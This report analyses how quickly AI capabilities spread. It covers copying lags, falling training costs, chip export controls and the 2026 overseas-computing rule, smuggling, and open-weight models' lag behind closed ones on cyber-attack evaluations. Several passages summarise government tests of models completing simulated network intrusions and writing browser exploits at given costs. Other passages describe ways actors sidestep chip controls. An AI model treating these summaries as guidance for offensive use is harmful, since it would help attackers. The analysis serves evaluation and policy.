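OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. It did not publish the training procedure, and it showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which kept rivals from training their own models on the full reasoning.

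Even so, several laboratories followed within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, two months after o1. In January 2025, about four months after o1, it released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights and a paper on the method. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 75.7% for o1. Ho accordingly places DeepSeek close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks.

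Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Ho puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵ but calls the figure a speculative guess. Ho assumes that OpenAI started from its existing model GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added comparatively little. The tenfold difference therefore mainly reflects the general-purpose models that the two companies started from. It does not show how much compute DeepSeek needed to add reasoning once it had a strong model, and Ho warns that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

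Some laboratories may have been faster still. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. This is hearsay, and it doesn't establish how good the result was. Even if it is true, Anthropic was probably more than two weeks behind, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

Other companies imitated R1's open release as well as its technology. Several Chinese laboratories followed DeepSeek in publishing their weights, and Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it released ERNIE 4.5 openly.

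### Who could copy, and what the demonstration contributed

The table counts the months from the first public presentation of the original to the publication of each follower, except for Gopher, where it counts to the end of training.

| Original | Follower | Months | What rivals knew about the method | Estimated training, original and follower | How close the follower came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
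| GPT-3 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 | Design and main settings | 3 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ operations | Better |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 | Design and main settings | $12 million and $1.7 million | Roughly equal |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold (academics) | 7 | An outline | 3 × 10²¹ and 1.4 × 10²¹ operations | 80% against 90% |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | The general approach | Perhaps 4 × 10²⁵, and 4 × 10²⁴ operations | Close on some benchmarks |

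The groups that succeeded in following these systems were all experts already. GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, and the difference in cost helps explain why academics could come close to matching AlphaFold 2 on their own but not GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model like GPT-3 in the two years after its release came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. Restricting access to chips and money would have done little to stop a specialised scientific system such as RoseTTAFold.

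Once Meta and BigScience had shared their weights, far more people could use a model like GPT-3 than could build one. By late 2022, according to Rethink Priorities, hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to run one without using an outside API. Running BLOOM for a day would cost about $240 and produce 150 million words. A good computer science graduate with some training in language models could set this up in about three months.

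The tasks compared in the table differed in size. Meta had to train a very large model from scratch, whereas DeepSeek could add reasoning to a strong model it had already built. Leading companies also had many more chips in 2024 than in 2020. So although rivals matched o1 soonest while knowing little about its training, the table alone doesn't show that copying has become faster or that secrecy makes no difference.

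DeepSeek also had a head start on the method. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that it later used to train R1. We can't tell from the release dates whether o1's release led the company to put much more effort into research it was already doing or changed little.

The difficulty with GPT-3 is that OpenAI's paper both showed that a very large language model worked and explained how to build one, so any rival who learned that it worked could also look up the method. The later surge of interest in the API suggests that the product also had an influence, but by then the method had been public for weeks. AlphaFold 2 comes closest to a demonstration without instructions, but the academics knew from DeepMind's outline which approaches to try.

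Separating the effect of seeing a working product from the effect of learning its method would require comparing three similar groups of developers, one that saw only the product, one that also received the method, and one that saw neither. No such comparison exists. These three systems are also famous partly because others imitated them so visibly, and failed attempts to copy other products might never have been published. The lags are therefore better evidence of how fast capable developers can reproduce a system than of how fast they usually do.

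## How fast does a known capability get cheaper to build, and can chip controls offset that?

Meta spent far less copying GPT-3 than OpenAI had spent developing it. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability tends to fall each year. How fast it falls determines how long a poorer rival must wait, and how much longer a government can make that rival wait by restricting chip sales.

### Why old capabilities get cheaper and the best models dearer

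*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, divides the path from money to capability into two steps. A developer first turns money into computing. The number of operations that each dollar buys is called hardware price-performance. The developer then turns those operations into a trained model, and algorithmic efficiency determines how many operations a given level of performance takes. So

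training cost = operations needed ÷ operations per dollar.

Suppose training a model with a certain capability takes 10²⁴ operations and a dollar buys 5 × 10¹⁷ of them, so training costs $2 million. A year later, better algorithms have cut the operations needed to 4 × 10²³, and better chips perform 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, so training costs about $570,000. The algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 and the chips by a factor of 1.4. These gains multiply, so the cost fell by a factor of 3.5.

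The figure of 1.4 is realistic. Pilz and colleagues cite research that found the price-performance of machine learning chips has doubled about every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. Algorithms improve less smoothly, in jumps as researchers find better network designs and training methods.

The leading companies benefit from the same improvements, but they use them to train larger models instead of saving the money. Since 2010, the computing used to train the largest models has roughly quadrupled every year. Chips improved by a factor of only 1.4 a year, so spending on the largest training runs must have almost tripled annually.

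Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this progress. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given standard, and the performance effect is that any given budget buys a better model. A company that spends heavily reaches a new capability first, a smaller company reaches it some time later, and eventually a university group or an individual can afford it. By then the first company has newer capabilities, so it can keep its lead indefinitely even as each older capability spreads.

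The lead loses its value when better performance stops being useful. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more has improved that very little since. Some dangerous capabilities may have a similar ceiling. If a model can already guide a novice through a procedure, a more capable model doesn't make the novice much more dangerous.

This model of diffusion assumes that each developer's budget stays constant, that everybody benefits equally from new methods, and that developers can use only the AI models they train themselves. In practice, leading developers raise their budgets and keep some of their methods secret. Secrecy lengthens the wait for everyone else, but the release or theft of an AI model's weights ends it immediately.

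### How long a poorer rival must wait

A short derivation gives the waiting time for a rival that has to train its own model. Let C be the cost of a capability when it first appears, B the most that the rival can spend, and k the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C ÷ kᵗ. The rival can afford the capability when this equals B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(k) years,

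where ln is the natural logarithm. Now suppose that a government multiplies the rival's cost by m, perhaps by forcing it to use worse chips or to buy from smugglers. The starting cost becomes m × C. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the control adds

ln(m) ÷ ln(k) years.

If k is 3 and m is 10, the added delay is 2.303 ÷ 1.099, or about 2.1 years. The table shows this calculation for a capability that first cost $300 million.

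| Rival's budget | Wait without a control | Wait if the control raises costs tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.0 years | 3.1 years |
| $10 million | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |
| $1 million | 5.2 years | 7.3 years |
| $100,000 | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |

The control adds the same 2.1 years in every row, regardless of the capability's original cost or the rival's budget. To double the delay to 4.2 years, the government has to raise the cost multiplier tenfold, from 10 to 100.

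Chip controls cause less delay for a rival that could afford the capability on the first day, because part of the cost increase only uses up its spare money. A rival with a budget of $1 billion could pay the original $300 million immediately. If controls raise the cost tenfold to $3 billion, it takes one year to fall back to $1 billion. The delay is also shorter if the rival's budget grows. If the budget doubles every year, the gap between cost and budget closes by a factor of 6 a year instead of 3, and a tenfold increase adds only 1.3 years to the wait for a rival that could not afford the capability at first.

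A government could also try to reduce k. If k fell from 3 to 2, the rival with $1 million would wait 8.2 years instead of 5.2, and the one with $100,000 would wait 11.6 years instead of 7.3. Slower progress therefore adds most to the wait of the poorest actors, who are the hardest to watch. Chip controls reduce k slightly for a rival if they cut it off from each new generation of hardware, because it then benefits only from better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and proposes securing the algorithms and training data that AI companies hold today. That would be harder than controlling chips. The closest precedent it cites for international export controls on a kind of software is from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen countries, added "intrusion software" to its list.

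### Estimates of the rate, and why they disagree

Some published estimates of k measure total cost, while others count only the operations needed, which leaves out improvements in chips. The figures for image classifiers and GPT-3 come from Pilz and colleagues. Those for language models in general come from *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery 2024), a Cambridge dissertation that draws on a study led by Epoch AI's Anson Ho and a report from the Center for a New American Security. The dissertation also gives the 44-fold figure for image classifiers.

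| What fell | Reported change | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an image classifier with 93% accuracy | Over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 | At least 3.8 |
| Cost of matching GPT-3 | To a tenth in two years | 3.2 |
| Operations for an image classifier, 2012 to 2019 | 44-fold | 1.7 |
| Operations for an image classifier, data to 2022 | Halved every nine months | 2.5 |
| Operations for a language model | Halved every 8.4 months | 2.7 |
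| Cost of a model at any given level | 1,000-fold in five years | 4.0 |

Multiplying the language-model figure of 2.7 by the yearly improvement in chips gives a k of about 3.8. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is wide, from 5.3 to 13 months, so with the same allowance for chips, k could be between 2.7 and 6.8. A tenfold control would then give a delay of 1.2 to 2.3 years, with a central estimate of 1.7. The value of 3 in the worked example is towards the cautious end of the range for k.

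The GPT-3 figure is a claim by Mosaic, which sold model training, about its own product. The 1,000-fold fall is a projection of past trends. Kembery uses it to calculate that training a small model like Microsoft's Phi-3 would cost about $83 in 2029, but warns that progress in making models smaller may plateau.

The value of k may also differ between developers. Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes that some inventions, including the transformer, save proportionally more computing at large scale than at small scale, so a volunteer group may gain less from them than the headline estimate. Secrecy has a similar effect, because followers cannot use an improvement until it leaks or someone reinvents it. However, developers who want only one narrow skill can save much more than those who need a model to be good at everything. A dangerous capability might be narrow in this way, and its cost would then fall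 faster than the general estimates suggest.

None of the estimates in the table covers the models of 2025 and 2026. Kembery described a possible "slipstream effect", in which frontier models help automate AI research and so make older capabilities cheaper to reproduce. If that is happening, k is now higher, and any given chip control delays reproduction by less than the older figures imply.

### When more actors want a capability than a government can watch

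The waiting-time formula covers one rival at a time. Sytsma's RAND framework, published in August 2026, describes how all the actors a government has to deal with respond as costs fall. Each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost drops, more actors find the capability worth having, and private demand grows further beyond the access the government will tolerate. The government has to block that excess demand, which can eventually take more enforcement than it can sustain, so controls can weaken even if policy stays the same.

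Sytsma concludes from this framework that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. One way to postpone failure is to choose enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that choice can matter. Suppose ten actors want a dangerous capability and a government spends $1 million a year watching each of them, for a total of $10 million a year. If the number of actors triples every year, after five years there are 2,430 and the bill is $2.4 billion a year. But perhaps the government can inspect a few chip sellers and cloud companies instead, so that the bill grows only with the square root of the number of actors. After five years it would be about $156 million a year, a large increase but one that a rich country could pay.

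Raising the cost of a capability mainly deters actors who were already close to giving up. Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from a capability that costs $300 million to build. Chip controls that raise the cost tenfold, to $3 billion, would make the attempt unprofitable for about a year, until the cost falls to $1 billion. A government that values the same capability at $20 billion would build it even at $3 billion. Chip controls are therefore least effective at deterring the actors with the most to gain, unless the controls make the necessary chips impossible to buy at any price.

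Sytsma calls the framework "stylized", and it is useful for showing how the parts fit together but not for predicting when a particular regime will fail. It also concerns acquisition in general, so chip prices no longer affect the decision of an actor who can download a model for free.

### What the compute gap has achieved so far

The case for chip controls rests largely on how much frontier developers spend on computing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that the leading AI companies spend far more on it than on researchers or data. They compare advanced chips with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments already restrict for export, and conclude that controls on chips "substantially limit the capabilities of rogue actors". The spending pattern supports controls against anyone trying to build a frontier model, but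 it is weaker evidence about rogue actors who want a capability from three years ago, because that capability now takes less computing to build.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Ho attributes the Chinese companies' shortage of computing partly to American export controls and partly to China's weaker production of AI chips. MiniMax and Zhipu AI are also start-ups with less money than their American competitors, so the controls can't account for the whole gap, and nobody knows how much computing the two companies would have bought without them.

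If the cost of building a capability falls threefold each year (k = 3), a company facing ten times the cost should be about 2.1 years behind. The observed lags are shorter. AISI put the lag for open-weight models on cyber skills at four to seven months, and Chinese companies build many of the leading open-weight models.

Part of the explanation is that the tenfold figure covers all computing, including experiments and service to customers. Ho finds that Chinese companies have fallen only moderately behind in the computing used to train individual models. Followers also save money by copying methods and by training on the answers of stronger models. Ho tentatively guesses that training on those answers shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. If it shrank the gap by a factor of four, the remaining 2.5-fold gap would correspond to ten months at the same value of k, much closer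 to what evaluators have measured.

In April 2026 Ho thought the gap in capabilities between American and Chinese companies was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. The American companies were building data centres with millions of chips, while the Chinese ones had trouble buying enough. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap "is actually widening". Chinese companies still keep reaching capability levels that American ones reached earlier, so chip controls have probably slowed them without stopping them.

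### The rule on overseas computing

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions on physical shipments.

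According to a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a chip seller to get a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work across them. A data centre that already provides this much has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

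The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American-owned buyers can qualify for an exemption. At the same time, BIS formally repealed most of a January 2025 rule, including its export classification for AI model weights. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. American policy now relies more heavily on controlling chips.

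KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), from a German AI news site, equates the threshold to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Total processing performance is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. With the 16-bit values common in training, the threshold is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. By a rough calculation, if the chips average 40% of that speed, they could do GPT-3's training in about 12 days, DeepSeek-R1's in about five months, and the 4 × 10²⁵ operations that Ho guesses for OpenAI's o1 in more than four years.

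These times assume the original training methods. If algorithms have become 2.7 times as efficient each year since R1 came out in January 2025, a developer could now match R1 in roughly three weeks with chips below the threshold. The rule therefore seriously hinders training a frontier model in a rented data centre, but barely hinders reproducing what frontier models could do two years ago.

### What the rule may do to Moonshot

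Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is particularly exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. Losing overseas computing could stretch the interval between its main releases from six months to a year or more, according to a Reuters report of 26 November summarised on a Taiwanese news site (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the company's plans thought that K4 might slip to mid-2027 and that computing available within China could not replace the overseas supply.

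Moonshot's actions offer some support for this. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company had cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. According to KIberblick, The Information had also described overseas Nvidia chips as decisive in the development of K3. But Moonshot has also rented more computing in Europe and intends to discuss training on Chinese chips, so it may lose less than the worst case assumes.

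The doubled interval is a forecast that unnamed insiders made one week after the rule took effect, and it applies only if Moonshot loses its foreign computing. On the old schedule, K4 was not due until about January 2027, so the rule had not yet made any release late. Chinese developers were also finding it harder to train on the answers of American models. According to the same Reuters report, this was one reason Zhipu AI, also called Z.AI, had missed a planned November release. The effects of the two measures will be hard to separate.

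If the forecast is right, K4 will arrive about six months late. With k at 3, a control that raised costs by a factor of 1.7 would cause the same delay. That is well below the tenfold increase in the worked example, although the delays would add up if every later release also took twice as long. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot might use the extra months to improve K4.

### Chips that reach China anyway

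Smuggling limits how far a control can raise costs. *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. Running 750 H100s takes roughly one megawatt, so this is more than a thousand times the new rule's threshold for a data centre.

Part of SemiAnalysis's evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships the goods to, while China records the country that made them, so a server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. SemiAnalysis infers that many of the servers contain AI chips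 because those in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade average $350,000 to $450,000 each. The inference is reasonable, but the public data can't confirm the firm's 1.5-gigawatt estimate, which depends on its private sources.

For a company that can buy smuggled chips, m is at most the factor by which smuggling raises their price. If smugglers charge double and computing is the only cost, the delay is ln(2) ÷ ln(3) years, or less than eight months. But smugglers may not be able to supply enough chips for the largest training runs, and a buyer cannot ask the manufacturer for repairs. The controls could therefore still hamper frontier projects while doing little to stop smaller ones.

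Chinese companies may also lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Even so, the November rule has disrupted the market. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), an item from an AI news service. That figure measures lost transactions, and some of the customers may find computing elsewhere.

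### When capability depends on computing at the time of use

So far the cost of a capability has meant the cost of training. Reasoning models such as o1 complicate this, because they become more accurate when they do more computing on each question. A person who downloads such a model's weights doesn't have to pay for training, but may still be unable to afford the computing needed for its best performance.

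The waiting-time formula also applies to the cost of running the model for a task, in place of the cost of training it. If a task takes $1 million of computing and that cost falls threefold a year, someone with the weights and $1,000 must wait 6.3 years. Chip controls that raise the cost tenfold add another 2.1 years. If the task takes only $500 of computing, the same person can do it today. To prevent that, controls would have to cover the few chips needed for such a small job, and chips are easiest to buy, hide or rent in small numbers.

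Controls on computing would hinder large operations more than small ones. Pilz and colleagues note that the supply of chips determines both how capable a model a developer can train and how many copies of it the developer can run. A criminal group might need one copy to break into one company, while a government attacking thousands of networks at once would need a large data centre. Governments that oversee such data centres could act against a harmful large-scale deployment even after the model has been trained.

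Research is another use that requires many copies of a model. Ho expects companies with more computing power to run more AI systems on their own research, which could widen their lead even if the tenfold gap stays the same. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that, under most plausible regimes for government restrictions, someone trying to automate forbidden AI research would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. Controlling the chips could therefore still prevent the research if the weights had already leaked.

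The November rule covers computing that data centres provide to Chinese companies, whether to train models or to run them. SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. One likely reason is that training requires many closely connected chips, whereas a company can answer customers' questions from small, separate sites. The rule's licence requirement for significant computing would not apply to these sites if each stayed below the threshold and they were not linked. An attacker could divide some work in the same way, such as searching many programs for flaws.

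## How far behind the leading closed models are models anyone can download?

Once anyone can download a model that has a capability, training costs no longer limit the spread of that capability. Several organisations have measured how long open-weight models take to reach a level that a closed model reached first. Most of their estimates of the average lag fall between three and ten months, depending on what they tested and how they calculated the lag.

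### How evaluators measure a lag

In published measurements, evaluators estimate the gap retrospectively, by taking the best open-weight model's score on a test and finding how long ago a closed model first scored as high. DeepSeek-R1, for example, beat several scores that o1-preview had reached about 4.3 months earlier.

Such a lag does not predict when open models will match today's best closed model. Suppose open and closed models both gain one point a month on some scale, and the open ones are four points behind. The lag is four months, and open models will also need four months to reach the leader's present score. Now the leader releases a model that scores 12 points higher. At the old pace, open models would need 16 months to match it, but the lag that day is still four months, because the leader passed the open models' current score four months ago. The lag starts to rise only four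 months later, once open models have passed the leader's old score, and it reaches 16 months just before they match the new one.

The lag also depends on whether it is counted from when closed models first reached a given level or from when they moved past it. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5, which scores 150.0, had come out more than eight months earlier. But GPT-5's level remained roughly the best available until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. Counted from that date, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

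### General capability

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models released since January 2023. For each score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach that score. On average, open models were 3.5 months behind, though the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3. Individual lags varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a time in 2024.

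Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it identified the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months, and the average difference in score was 8 points. OpenAI took more than eight months to make a similar gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

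The four-month figure is low partly because the test for catching up is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The change from about three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened, since the method changed and the earlier estimate's confidence interval includes both figures.

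Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and early 2026, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. This gap differs from the one between open-weight and closed models, because some Chinese models are closed and Meta's Llama models kept the open-weight lag shorter than the Chinese one until mid-2024.

### Cyber skills

The lag of four to seven months that AISI reported in July 2026 came from two kinds of test. In one, the models had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and finding flaws in software. Eighteen tasks were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 needed one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as two closed models from four months earlier,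 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This held at every level of difficulty, although the comparison is rough at the hardest level, which had only eight tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", its simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

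The comparable lag for open models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months. AISI measured that internally and has not published the details, so outsiders can't check how much the gap narrowed.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repeating a weak attempt may not get the attacker any further. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its costs may have differed.

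The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, a lag of four months, and GPT-5.2 in overall capability, a lag of six months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) later estimated a somewhat longer lag for the next version, GLM-5.3. On a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cyber tests, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.

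### Catching up with Claude Mythos

AISI warned in July that its results did not predict how soon open models would match the jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open models at first fell well short of it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model released three months after Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six for a newer version of Mythos Preview in May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

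The difference was larger when the models had to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The testers gave them 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models wrote one for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 wrote none.

By September an open model had made progress on this skill too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, but an outside test supports their finding. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked backwards from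 published security fixes to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Such exploits can be used during the "patch gap", the time after a fix is published but before the update reaches users' machines. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so the test doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, provides stronger evidence. It compares Moonshot's newest model with Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. These have better defences than the older ones, including real-time antivirus software and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two,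 a difference that could easily be chance. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held" since July. The comparison is with Mythos 5, not April's Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, anyone could download Mythos Preview's level of hacking skill about seven months after Anthropic announced it. Moonshot released its model before the American rule on overseas computing took effect, so the result can't be used to judge how well that rule works.

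### Why the estimates differ

The table also includes a spring 2026 analysis of when the first closed model and the first open model passed each of a series of scores on 17 benchmarks.

| What the evaluators tested | Date of estimate | Lag in months | When they counted an open model as level |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability since 2023 | October 2025 | 3.5 | Its score was not significantly lower |
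| General capability in early 2026 | May 2026 | 4, or 6 | Its score was not significantly lower, or was higher |
| Nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 | It passed the same score |
| Eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 | It passed the same score |
| Narrow cyber tasks and a simulated network | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | It performed similarly |
| Three better-defended networks | December 2026 | 4 to 5 | It performed similarly |

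The longest lags are measured on private benchmarks, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. Developers can train a model on a public test's questions, or on very similar problems, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, so it warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too low.

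But the private figure may be too high. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical mistakes can lower a model's score. Some closed developers have also had access to material from supposedly private tests. The 17-benchmark analysis also required judgement, because no benchmark covers every model. An AI model first decided which of roughly 110 comparisons to keep, and the researchers overruled some of its decisions.

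CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 illustrate how much the choice of test matters. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Are the questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting software tools in another programming language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Writing exploits for browser flaws (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| Repairing faults in published software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 |
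| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6 | 99.5 |

Zhipu AI described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that CAISI wrote, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The fact that PortBench is unpublished can't explain the whole pattern, since the gap is also wide on ExploitBench, which is public. The science and mathematics tests are now so easy for both models that the scores no longer separate them. For a dangerous capability near the limit of what models can do, the gap will probably be closer to the one on the harder tests.

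Closed models also have a larger lead on long tasks. On AISI's evidence, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and almost seven on the 32-step attack. When later steps depend on earlier ones, small differences in reliability compound. A model with a 98% chance of getting each of 32 steps right completes the sequence 52% of the time, while one with a 95% chance completes it 19% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so the effect is usually weaker than this. Still, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, attributes the remaining gap less to knowledge of security than to reliability over long operations. That gap may be closing too. No publicly evaluated model could solve any of Irregular's long scenarios at the end of 2025, but closed models began to do so in early 2026 and Kimi K3 did by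 the summer.

### Models that the leaders have not released

Evaluators usually measure the lag from a closed model's release, but the capability exists earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). If another developer waited that long to release a closed model, and an open model matched it four months after release, the lag counted from the end of training would be about 11 months.

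The extra time benefits only the developer and anyone it gives early access. The date of the open release matters most for when everyone can get a capability, whichever date the evaluators start from.

### Leaps and catch-up

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading laboratory finds a new approach and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did, partly by distillation, and close in. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because old tests become too easy.

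SemiAnalysis concludes that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of AI development. In the early scaling era, Meta's Llama 2 was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on SemiAnalysis's combined score, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind that model, and an improved R1 caught up in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the current era of models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

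Three eras are too few to establish such a rule, and the analysts chose the starting models and the tests with hindsight. The last step is a halving only if Opus 4.5 is the model to match. The analysts also report that Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

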